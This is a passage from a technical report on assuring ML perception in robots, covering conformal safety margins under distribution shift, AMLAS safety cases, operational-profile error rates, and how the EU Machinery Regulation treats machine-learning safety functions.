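New rooms need not be this bad. If the refurbished rooms have different wallpaper, a depth camera will barely register the change and the failure rate will stay the same. Glass tables would be more serious, because a depth camera may measure the floor beneath them, so the detector would have nothing to draw a box around. A margin works well for boxes that are slightly too small or slightly out of place, but to cover an obstacle with no box, it would have to stretch from the nearest box to the far side of that obstacle, perhaps several metres away. Mei and colleagues' software keeps the 15 most likely boxes in every view, far more than there are chairs, which should make complete misses rarer.

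The failure rate can also rise when the mix of rooms changes, even if no new kind of room appears. In another invented example, 90 per cent of rooms are tidy, with a failure rate of 2 per cent, and 10 per cent are cluttered, with a failure rate of 82 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, so the margin meets its target. If the share of cluttered rooms rises to 30 per cent, the overall rate becomes 26 per cent. This is the problem with averages described in the first section. Developers can set a separate margin for each kind of room, but they need enough examples of each and a reliable way to recognise the kind. Otherwise the guarantee depends on the accuracy of their operational profile, the estimated probability of each kind of input in actual use.

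### A limit on how much coverage is lost

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) calculated how far coverage can fall when the examples and the new case come from different distributions. They measured the difference by the *total variation distance* d, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the refurbished hospital, d is at most 0.1.

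Their method also allows developers to give each sample room i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, for example a lower weight for older rooms. The margin then comes from a weighted ranking of the scores. For independently drawn rooms, the result implies

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − 2 Σ_i w_i d_i / (w_1 + … + w_N + 1)

where d_i is the distance between the distribution that room i came from and the current one. With 100 equally weighted rooms and every d_i equal to 0.1, the last term is about 0.2, so the failure rate is at most 30 per cent. This is looser than the 19 per cent above, because that calculation used the exact form of the change. The formula also applies when the change is gradual or has no such simple description.

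Weights are most useful when developers know roughly when the change happened. Suppose that 50 of the 100 rooms date from before a major refurbishment and have a distance of 0.5, while the other 50 date from after it and have a distance of 0. With equal weights, the upper limit on the failure rate is almost 60 per cent. Giving each old room a weight of 0.1 lowers the limit to about 19 per cent. However, the 50 old rooms then count as only five, so the margin is based on fewer effective examples.

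Nobody knows d when the robot is in use. Estimating it requires data from the new rooms, and with enough labelled data from those rooms, developers could calculate a new margin instead. The bound is therefore more useful for planning than for operation, since it can help a hospital decide how much change to allow before it collects new sample rooms. The bound also holds if d measures the difference between the distributions of scores instead of rooms, so a change that leaves the detector's errors the same does not reduce coverage, however different the rooms look.

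### Adjusting the margin after each failure

Another method avoids assumptions about the distribution by changing the margin during operation. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès update the tolerance after each new case t:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 if it was large enough, ε is the target failure rate, and γ is a step size that the developers choose. A failure lowers the tolerance, so the next margin comes from a higher position in the ranking. A success raises the tolerance slightly and can shrink the next margin.

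If the target and the initial tolerance are both 10 per cent and γ is 0.005, a failure lowers the tolerance by 0.45 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05. The two balance when one case in ten is a failure. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases, the average failure rate differs from the target by at most

(max(ε_1, 1 − ε_1) + γ) / (γT)

whatever the cases are like, even if an opponent chooses them. With these settings, the average is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 2 points after 10,000.

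This is a strong result for a shop that forecasts demand every day, because good forecasts later in the week can offset a bad one on Monday. A robot cannot offset a collision this way. If the robot with 100 sample rooms moved to a building where even the largest score in the sample was too small a margin, its first failure would change the margin from the 91st smallest score to the 92nd. It would fail in 21 rooms in a row before the tolerance fell so low that the formula required a 101st score, which does not exist, and the margin became infinite.

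With an infinite margin, the robot treats the whole room as occupied and does not move, which the update rule counts as a success. After nine such rooms, the tolerance has risen enough for the margin to become finite again, and the robot fails in the tenth. This cycle repeats indefinitely. The robot fails every time it moves, but its average failure rate still approaches 10 per cent, as the theorem requires.

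A larger step size speeds up the response. With γ at 0.1, a single failure switches the margin to the largest score in the sample. But the margin also shrinks faster in easy conditions. After 30 consecutive safe rooms, the tolerance would reach 40 per cent and the margin would be only the 61st smallest score, leaving the robot poorly prepared for the next difficult room. Developers could prevent this by capping the tolerance at its initial value. The robot would then be more cautious than necessary in easy buildings, but the limit on excess failures would still hold.

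The rule also requires information about whether each case was a failure. In the sample rooms, the developers know where the chairs are. In a new building, the robot can detect a collision, but it may pass a chair missing from its map without detecting the error. If the software counts only collisions as failures, it treats such near misses as successes and shrinks the margin. A runtime monitor could supply some of the missing information, but its own errors would then affect the margin.

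Adaptive methods work better for predictions that the robot can check almost immediately. When the software predicts where a person will be in one second, it can measure the error one second later, and a small error usually does no harm. Dixit co-wrote an earlier paper on this use, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2023). A robot that makes several predictions a second could adapt its margin within minutes, whereas one that can check its predictions only once per room might need months.

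### Looking again and recalculating

A robot can also respond to change by collecting better evidence before it moves. *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot with a camera on the end of its arm. The robot visits the same rooms repeatedly, and people may move the furniture between visits. As it drives, it points the arm camera around corners and behind boxes, where its map may be out of date.

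Their software estimates how likely each object is to be where the map shows it. In simplified form, the estimate is a/(a + b), where a counts the evidence that the object has stayed in place and b counts the evidence that it has moved. Counts of 9 and 1 give 0.9, as do counts of 90 and 10, but the variance is about nine times as large with the smaller counts. When directing the camera, the software gives priority to uncertain objects near the planned path. If the estimate for an object falls below a threshold, the software rebuilds that part of the map. The arm may move the camera only in ways that hardly disturb the robot's route, because driving takes priority.

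In real tests in rooms that did not change during the run, Qian and colleagues found lower navigation risk and more consistent maps than with a camera that did not seek out such regions. They also demonstrated how the system responds to furniture they had deliberately moved. A single look can reveal that a cabinet has moved since the last visit, which a fixed margin cannot do. However, a second look helps only if the network can recognise the object, and a network that misses a glass table from one side may well miss it from the other.

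This approach could be combined with the guarantee of Mei and colleagues. However, a moving arm gives the robot many more viewpoints, and the worst-viewpoint score would have to cover all of them. The margin would probably be larger as a result, at least until the additional views had shown some of the space to be free.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Berlin, updates the set of safe movements instead of the map. An exact calculation of which combinations of position, speed and direction are safe takes too long to repeat for every new observation, so Derajić trains a neural network on solutions computed in advance. During operation, the network produces a new safety function V from each observation:

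V = d − r

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and r is a non-negative correction for the robot's motion. The robot is safe if V is positive. For example, a robot 0.7 metres from a wall is heading straight for it and can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared. At 1 metre per second it needs 0.5 metres to stop, so V is 0.2 and the robot is safe. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres, so V is −1.3 and a collision is unavoidable.

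The network learns only r, which can shrink the safe region but never enlarge it. Even a badly trained network therefore cannot mark the inside of a known obstacle as safe, though it can underestimate the braking distance. In simulations and on real ground robots and drones, the method avoided collisions better than rules based on distance alone, especially around moving obstacles, which the guarantee of Mei and colleagues does not cover.

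This protection applies only to obstacles that the perception component reports. If the detector misses a chair, d is the distance to something else, and V can be positive right up to the collision. Developers could allow for some of the detector's errors by calculating d from the enlarged boxes of Mei and colleagues. The size of those boxes would still depend on how closely the sample rooms resemble the building where the robot works.

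## Building a safety case before deployment

The safety margins in the previous section are reliable only if the sample rooms resemble the building where the robot will work, and no formula can establish that they do. Before deployment, someone has to argue from evidence that they do, and make similar arguments about the training data, the tests and the hardware. A safety case organizes these arguments under one main claim, that the system is acceptably safe. Smaller claims support the main claim, and evidence supports each of the smallest claims.

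*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that concerns machine learning. The paper demonstrates the method on a stop-sign detector for an imaginary driverless car in the UK. The example explains how the argument works but is not evidence that any real detector is safe.

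Developers work through the six stages of AMLAS while they build the component, and go back whenever a later stage exposes a problem. Each stage has a template of claims with blanks to fill in.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The detector meets the safety requirements that follow from the car's hazards, in a defined environment | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the car, the detector and the environment |
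| Requirements | Measurable targets for the network capture those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| Data | The images are good enough to build and check the network | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| Training | The developers chose a suitable network and built it in a suitable way | A log of decisions; results on the developers' own test images |
| Verification | The network meets its targets on images that played no part in its development | Independent tests; mathematical proofs where feasible |
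| Deployment | The detector still meets the safety requirements inside the car | Tests on the car's hardware; a log of assumptions; monitoring |

### What the detector has to achieve

A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at speed. In the scope stage, engineers decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this number by the number of stop signs the car will pass in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the engineers also work out how many of those images the detector has to get right, and from how far away.

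Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of images, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A car travelling at about 45 mph can stop within 80 metres if it responds in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

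The 95 per cent requirement should state whether it applies to each sign or to the average over all images. A detector that always finds 19 signs and never finds the twentieth can meet the average. If the requirement applies to each sign, the detector must find every sign in at least 95 per cent of its images. A car at 30 mph covers 80 metres in 6 seconds, so a detector processing 10 images a second could miss a sign in 3 of the 60 images taken over that distance.

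The scope stage fails when the description of the environment omits a scene the robot later meets. For example, if the engineers describe stop signs as fixed to posts, a stop board held by a road worker is outside the scope, so nobody sets a requirement, collects images or runs a test for it. The finished argument has no visible gap because all its claims are about signs on posts.

In the requirements stage, developers turn the safety requirements into a target they can measure on a set of images. The example uses mean average precision, the kind of score described in the first section, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network must score at least 0.90 and keep that score across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. With three or four levels each, these six conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

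The developers have to justify replacing three requirements with one score. A detector that finds 90 per cent of signs and never raises a false alarm can score 0.90, although it is required to find signs in 95 per cent of images. The score also measures position by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes in the image, so the developers have to show that it catches errors of more than 1.2 metres on the road. Even a well-justified target covers only the listed conditions, which do not include smoke or snow. A network could therefore meet every target and still fail in smoke like that at the fire in Las Vegas.

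### German images for a British car

The images in the example come from Germany. The developers remove any images with signs that British roads don't have, and argue that the camera used in Germany is comparable to the car's. They train the people who label the images to draw each box around the whole sign, including any hidden part. The developers then check a random sample of the labels.

The developers also need equal numbers of images for every sign in the UK's Highway Code. They discard some images of speed limit signs, which are too common, and merge warnings about particular kinds of wildlife, which are too rare, into one class. Images of heavy rain are also too rare, so they add artificial rain to other images.

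A network trained on artificial rain may fail in a real downpour, because the artificial rain may reproduce streaks across the picture but not the spray behind a lorry or a drop on the lens. The network could also learn from the German images to expect signs on the right of the picture, where most of them appear because traffic in Germany keeps to the right. Removing the irrelevant signs does not correct this.

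The developers choose YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, and start from a version that has already worked in a driverless lorry. They train many candidates, test them on their own test images and select the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They log the reason for each decision.

Choosing the best of many candidates makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true error rate of 5 per cent, and each makes its errors independently on 1,000 test images. The best of them will typically show an error rate of about 3.7 per cent by luck alone. Two candidates with equal scores on familiar images may also behave very differently in conditions they have not seen before, such as smoke, and those scores can't be used to tell which will do better there.

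### Fog by formula and the car's own computer

AMLAS keeps verification independent of development. The testers use images that the developers have not worked with and include hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. When they cannot photograph a case, they create it artificially.

The fog test in the example uses DeepCert, a method that models fog mathematically and increases it step by step. In an illustrative graph, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5. If the car will not normally meet thicker fog, the developers can argue that the detector is robust enough. DeepCert can also prove that no amount of fog below a certain level changes the label of any image in the verification set. Testing cannot prove this because it checks only some fog levels. However, Paterson and colleagues note that formal proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks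 that industry uses.

The proof also applies only to fog as the model represents it and to the images in the set. If the model spreads fog evenly over the picture, like the artificial haze in the road-sign experiment of Vardal and colleagues, fog on a real road could hide a distant sign in conditions that the proof appears to cover.

Before deployment, engineers in the example compress the network to run on the car's small computer by storing its weights less precisely. This can make the detector less accurate, so they repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. They also log the assumptions behind the safety argument, including the kinds of input they expect, and plan how to notice when these no longer hold. The argument is weakest where it relies on an assumption the car cannot check. For example, if the engineers assume a clean lens and the car cannot detect a thin film of frost,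 the assumption can fail on a cold morning without raising an alarm.

Development teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment advice, wildfire alerts and emergency braking for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports on a project to demonstrate a complete safety case for a machine-learning component in the braking system. These applications are evidence that developers can follow the method, but not that it prevents accidents. How to define precise safety metrics and how to keep the evidence valid during use are still open questions, according to Paterson and colleagues.

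*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) argues that AMLAS does not adequately address changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light, and proposes an extension called AMLAS-r. The criticism seems partly right. AMLAS requires tests across a range of conditions and monitoring after deployment, but whether a detector is safe enough can depend on how often each condition occurs, which a list of conditions does not include.

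### From a system target to a limit on errors

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to connect a safety target for a whole robot with the error rate of its classifier. Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects structures such as oil pipelines and wind-farm cables, then docks by itself.

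Experts begin with a *hazard and operability study*, in which they examine each flow of data in the robot and apply guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value". For the flow from the object detector to the path planner, "wrong value" could mean a misclassified object, which could bring the robot too close to a pipeline or cause a collision. The experts describe the chain of events from cause to consequence, then combine several chains in a *fault tree*, a diagram of the failures that lead to an accident. Small probabilities roughly add up when any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, and probabilities multiply when several independent failures must happen together.

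This example uses invented figures to show how a safety target for a whole mission sets a limit on detector errors. The operator accepts a probability of 0.001 per mission that the vehicle comes too close to a structure. Thruster and position faults account for 0.0004, which leaves 0.0006 for missions on which the detector misclassifies a structure and a sonar backup also fails. If the backup fails one time in 50, independently of the detector, the detector may make a dangerous error on at most 0.0006 × 50 = 0.03 of missions. With 20 independent classifications per mission, the limit is about 0.0015 per classification.

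If the backup failed whenever the detector did, as Cruise's fallback failed along with its perception, the limit would be about 50 times stricter, at 0.00003. Only dangerous errors count towards the limit, such as a car labelling a red light green. Labelling a green light red mostly causes delay.

Dong and colleagues set no numerical target for the top event of the fault tree. They suggest using the safety record of human divers and remote operators as the standard, but data on human performance is lacking, and they urge operators to start collecting it.

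Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report a similar difficulty on the railways. Assuming that a human driver makes one error in 1,000 hours leads to strict requirements for a driverless train's perception. But recent studies found that drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility, which would justify a much looser standard. The safe.trAIn research project considers it appropriate for perception to fail on 1 per cent of the occasions when the train needs it. Thomas and Conrad also expect evidence about a single machine-learning component to be too weak for most safety-critical uses, so they recommend adding conventional components or a second, dissimilar network.

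### Weighting errors by how often each scene occurs

To check a classifier against its limit, developers need its error rate in actual use. This depends on the operational profile. If scenes of kind i have probability p_i and the classifier is wrong on a share e_i of them, the overall error rate is

λ = Σ_i p_i e_i

The table applies this sum to a classifier with invented error rates, before and after smoke becomes more common.

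| Scene | Error rate | Share before | Errors before | Share after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.81 | 0.0008 |
| Dim | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Smoky | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| All scenes | | 1.00 | 0.0038 | 1.00 | 0.0217 |

The overall error rate rises from 0.0038 to 0.0217, almost six times as high, although the classifier has not changed. Even before this rise, smoky scenes cause more than half of the errors while making up 1 per cent of all scenes. If the limit is 0.005 and smoky scenes replace clear ones, the classifier exceeds it once more than about 1.6 per cent of scenes are smoky.

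For the same reason, a balanced dataset, which AMLAS recommends for development, can give misleading results when used for testing. With equal numbers of clear, dim and smoky images, this classifier would have an error rate of 7 per cent, which does not apply to any real place. Developers should therefore report a separate error rate for each kind of scene and weight them by the operational profile.

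The rare scenes need the most testing. If the error rate of 0.2 in smoke comes from 4 errors in 20 images, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.06 and 0.44. The overall rate would then be between 0.0024 and 0.0062, a range that includes the limit. Testing 200 more smoky images would narrow this range a lot, while another 1,000 clear images would hardly change it.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

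Dong and colleagues apply the same sum to much smaller units, which they call cells. They rely on the observation that, in real image collections, two images with different correct labels always differ by some minimum amount. If a cell is smaller than that amount, all the images in it should have the same correct label.

Dong and colleagues first demonstrate the method on a puzzle from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier labels points on a square. They divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. To estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, they place a smooth hump over every collected point and add up the humps, so that cells near many points receive a high probability. To estimate the error rate in a cell, they classify random points inside it and count the wrong answers. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

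The table compares their results for this puzzle and two other artificial datasets with the classifier's error rate on ordinary test points.

| Dataset | Errors on test points | Average error over all cells | Error weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens puzzle | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens puzzle, weighting raises the error rate from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most of the points are. An unweighted average would understate the classifier's error rate in use.

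The difference between the weighted estimate and the test result is harder to explain. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates the same quantity, yet on the sparse dataset it is almost ten times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low average over cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. The average is probably also low because of how they treat cells that contain no collected points. They have no correct label for these cells, so they use the classifier's own majority answer. A classifier that is consistently wrong in such a cell therefore appears to make no errors there. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data.

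The problem matters most for unseen scenes, which correspond to empty cells. The study's margin of error does not reveal the problem, because it allows for random variation in the samples but not for a wrong assumption about the labels. For the Siemens puzzle, even the 97.5 per cent upper bound is only 0.49 per cent, well below the error rate on the test points.

### Why images are harder

Each image from the underwater vehicle has 256 by 256 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. Splitting each number's range in two would produce 2^196,608 cells, almost all of them empty.

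Dong and colleagues therefore train another network to compress each image to eight numbers, and estimate the operational profile from these. They turn the compressed descriptions back into images, choose some at random, test the classifier on small variations of each, and take a weighted average of the results. They assume that the choice of images is the main source of uncertainty, and ignore errors in the estimated profile and in the error rates of individual cells. They also assume that the collected images represent actual use, but concede that this may not hold in practice, because developers usually collect training data in a balanced way.

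Compression could hide a change in the environment. The reconstructed underwater images keep the main features of the objects but blur the background, which may show the first signs of murky water.

The cells are also very small. For the underwater images, every pixel value in a cell must be within 0.06 of its value in the central image. Halving the light changes a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which puts the darker image in a different cell. Good results around daylight images are therefore not evidence about dusk, so someone still has to collect images at dusk.

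The simulated vehicle had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Dong and colleagues trained one version of the vehicle's detector normally and another with *adversarial training*, which adds images altered to cause mistakes. Adversarial training reduced the estimated misclassification rate. Weighting the rate by expected use made little difference, because the estimated pattern of use was fairly even.

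The physical robot was a wheeled Jackal that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training made its detector more robust to small changes in the image, but average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. On a standard collection of small photographs, adversarial training almost doubled the ordinary test error, from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent, but lowered the estimated misclassification rate. A developer choosing only by test accuracy would therefore pick a different network from one choosing only by the estimated rate, and the study does not establish which network would fail less often in use.

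### What a run of successes can support

A simpler kind of evidence comes from running the robot and counting failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, the 95 per cent confidence limit that earlier sections applied to flights and rooms. Supporting the limit of 0.0015 for the underwater vehicle would require 2,000 classifications without a dangerous error, or about 3,200 in total with one such error.

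The trials must be independent. If the 2,000 images came from only 20 missions, and an error on any mission usually affected most of its images, the evidence would be closer to that from 20 trials. The limit would then be about 14 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

Test trials must have the same mix of scenes as actual use. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 trials without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, and 1 per cent of the trials involve smoke. If smoke then rises to 10 per cent of scenes, the same trials support only a rate below 1 per cent, because all the failures could occur in smoke. In general, the limit must be multiplied by the largest factor by which any kind of scene has become more common. The trials set no limit on the failure rate in kinds of scene they did not include.

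Updating the software also weakens the evidence, because the earlier trials tested the old version. A company that releases a new version every month and can run 1,000 independent trials in that time can never show a failure rate below 0.3 per cent from the current version's trials alone. It can also replay stored images through the new version, but these count as new trials only if the developers did not use them to improve the software. Replay also leaves out how the robot's own movements affect what it sees.

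### An argument for a decision already made

Developers begin a safety case by claiming that the robot is acceptably safe, then look for evidence to support that claim. If the company has already announced a launch date, the developers have strong reasons to find enough evidence, and the safety case may then rationalise a decision the company made for commercial reasons.

In the stop-sign example, developers could turn a failure into a pass by changing definitions afterwards. When the wildlife signs failed the requirement for equal numbers, the developers merged them into one class. That may be sensible, but developers who can redefine the classes can meet almost any requirement for balance. Similarly, if the detector fails at a fog level of 0.5, someone who wants it to pass can decide afterwards that the car will never drive in fog above 0.4.

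Independent review is one safeguard against tuning a detector to its test. Under AMLAS, developers do not see the verification images, so they cannot adjust the network to fit them. Reviewers can also insist that the pass mark and the expected fog level be fixed before anyone sees the results. They need a record of every attempt, because repeating a test raises the chance of a lucky pass. A detector with a true failure rate of 3/n has only a 5 per cent chance of passing n trials without a failure, but if a company can run the test ten times with fresh images and report only the best result, the chance rises to 40 per cent.

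Reviewers who are independent of the development team can still depend on the company. Exponent's report on Cruise shows that hired reviewers can reach unwelcome conclusions, but Cruise commissioned it after a crash, when the company could no longer avoid the question. Reviewers may also share the developers' blind spots. If they accept an environment description that mentions only stop signs on posts, they will not ask about stop signs held by workers.

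The safety case can also include explicit doubts. Thomas and Conrad argue that few claims about machine learning are simply true or false, so developers should record how uncertain each one is. They recommend writing the safety case alongside development so that it can guide design decisions while the product can still be changed. They also describe a proposal to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many small parts, each with its own requirements, training data and tests. Developers can then see when a part such as "smoke at dusk" has no test images, which an average over the whole ODD would hide.

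Putting a probability on a doubt can change the decision. In the smoke example, suppose the developers think there is a 90 per cent chance that smoke will stay at 1 per cent of scenes and a 10 per cent chance that it will reach 10 per cent. The expected error rate is 0.9 × 0.0038 + 0.1 × 0.0217 = 0.0056, which is above the limit of 0.005, even though the rate in the more likely case, 0.0038, is below it. The developers could then improve the classifier in smoke or keep the robot out of smoke. But the 10 per cent is a judgement, and people under pressure can adjust it to suit themselves as easily as they can choose a convenient fog level.

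The remaining reply is that data from actual use can correct a biased safety case. Dong and colleagues propose re-estimating the main quantities in their calculation during operation. The operational profile is the easiest of these to check. If smoke goes from 1 per cent of scenes to 10 per cent, it should appear about 100 times in 1,000 scenes instead of about 10, which is an obvious change. Counting errors is slower, because 1,000 scenes would contain only about 4 errors before the change and 22 after it, and someone would have to label the scenes to find them.

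A robot that fails to recognise smoke will not count its encounters with it, so the operator also needs outside information, such as reports from the fire service. Field data can show that launching was a mistake, but they arrive only after the robot has begun to expose people to the risk, so they cannot replace evidence gathered before the launch.

These replies are most convincing when the company commits in advance to conditions under which it would stop. If no result could have delayed the launch, the safety case had no influence on the decision. The conditions should still apply after the launch, because any of the changes below can invalidate part of the evidence. The table is this report's own application of AMLAS and the operational-profile calculation.

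| What changes | Evidence that no longer holds | What to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke becomes more common | The overall error rate | Recalculate the sum with the new shares; retest in smoke if the old estimate came from few images |
| A new kind of scene appears | Any claim that the tests cover the ODD | Collect and label examples; keep the robot away from such scenes until it passes |
| Developers update the network | All its measured error rates | Repeat verification with unused images, together with the runtime monitor |
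| Engineers change the camera or computer | The claim that the test images and hardware match the robot | Compare the new images with the old ones and repeat the tests on the new hardware |
| The robot moves to another city | The operational profile, and possibly the error rates | Estimate a new profile and test under supervision before relying on the old results |

Some problems will not fit any such list. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that used AMLAS to build a safety case for a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once the system was in use, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified during design. The system could detect a cancer correctly but mark only part of the affected tissue. The team had to go back to the first stage and reassess the hazards.

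## What European law and safety standards require of a robot that detects people

The law where a robot is sold determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine its safety case. For example, a manufacturer might want to sell a warehouse robot in the European Union. The robot carries pallets at up to 1.5 metres per second along aisles where people also walk, and the manufacturer is considering two designs. In the first, a safety-rated laser scanner stops the robot for anything inside a protective zone. In the second, a trained camera system recognises people and sets the robot's speed, with no scanner as a backup.

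### A scanner that stops for anything

A safety laser scanner measures distance with laser pulses. A rotating mirror sweeps the pulses through a flat, horizontal fan, usually at about shin height. If the pulses are half a degree apart, neighbouring beams are 4.4 centimetres apart at 5 metres, too close for an adult's lower leg to fit between them.

The manufacturer draws a protective zone in this plane. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it stops from full speed in 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres. The zone must reach at least that far, plus an allowance for measurement errors and for people who walk towards the robot. At 0.5 metres per second the robot stops within 0.23 metres, so the scanner can switch to a smaller zone when the robot slows down.

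The scanner does not need to classify objects because the robot stops for all of them, whether a person on crutches, a pallet or a cardboard box. This rules out classification errors, but it also means the robot stops for a loose strip of plastic film.

The scanner cannot detect anything entirely above or below its scanning plane, including raised forks, a hole in the floor and a load that sticks out from a shelf. Suppose a plank sticks out 1 metre into the aisle from a rack, above the plane, and the scanner detects only the rack's leg. The leg triggers a stop when it is 1.2 metres away, but the end of the plank is then only 20 centimetres away. The robot covers that distance within its response time, before it begins to brake, and hits the plank at full speed. A worker who leans out from a raised platform is in the same danger.

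### What performance level d means

The international standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, requires the system that detects people to reach performance level d. ISO 13849-1 defines these levels, which run from a to e, with e the most demanding. Level d corresponds to an average probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

At the weaker end of that range, a robot that works 5,000 hours a year has a 0.5 per cent chance of such a failure each year. A fleet of 100 would have about one every two years. A failure can injure someone only if a person is in the robot's way before anyone discovers the fault.

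The hourly probability covers equipment faults, such as a broken circuit that prevents the scanner from triggering a stop. It does not cover a working scanner's failure to detect the plank. ISO 13849-1 also requires measures against design mistakes, but the hourly probability does not measure how well a sensor suits the scenes where it is used.

This distinction matters more for the camera system. Its computer could reach level d even if its network misses people in dark clothing, because a missed person is not a hardware fault. Suppose the manufacturer wanted to show by testing alone that the network dangerously misses a person less than once in a million hours. By the rule of three, it would need 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous miss. One hundred robots would take six years to collect those hours, and neither the network nor the mix of scenes could change in that time.

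Intertek (2025), a commercial testing company, says that ISO 13849 and a similar standard, IEC 62061, call for behaviour that engineers can define, trace and repeat, and that neither was written with machine learning in mind.

### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

These standards are voluntary, but the law behind them is binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Robots that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before that date can stay on sale. The regulation covers the warehouse robot but not cars, and it excludes aircraft to the extent that aviation law already covers the same risks.

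A manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and meet the essential health and safety requirements that follow from it. Manufacturers usually meet these requirements by applying *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the Commission has cited for this purpose. A product that complies with them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. A manufacturer may use another method but must then justify it.

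Under the chapter on mobile machinery, an autonomous machine has two main options. It can work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or it can carry devices that detect nearby people and obstacles. Where relevant, it must also have a function that lets a human supervisor receive information from it and stop it remotely. Only the second option is possible in a warehouse with people in the aisles, and both designs are attempts to implement it.

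Other requirements fit the scanner better than the camera. If a component of a protective device fails or is missing, the machine must stop or be unable to start. A scanner with a broken motor can detect the fault and stop the machine. When a neural network fails to detect a person in a camera image, no component has broken, so this rule has no effect.

The regulation also requires that errors in the control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". Read literally, this would rule out any network that could miss a person. Under the general principles, however, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible. The regulation does not specify how close a trained detector must come.

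Further requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to operate with some autonomy. They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. They must also record data on safety-related decisions made by software, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year so that authorities can check the machine's conformity. Investigators could use such records to learn what the software registered before a collision, as they did with Uber's data in Tempe.

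### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" also determines who checks the product. Part A of the regulation's first annex lists six categories for which a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess conformity. Two of them concern safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one covering safety components sold separately and the other covering systems built into a machine.

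Part B includes ordinary protective devices that detect people, such as laser scanners. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers of Part B products can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they too need a notified body.

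The camera network learns from images before sale. The manufacturer then freezes its weights, so it always gives the same output for the same image. People disagree about whether this counts as self-evolving behaviour.

Intertek (2025) argues that it can. In its interpretation, the criterion is the system's ability to adapt its behaviour based on what it has learned, whether or not it continues learning after sale. A summary on the company's site, *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, extends this to models with fixed parameters that were trained to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells testing services and would gain from a broad reading, but its argument still deserves consideration.

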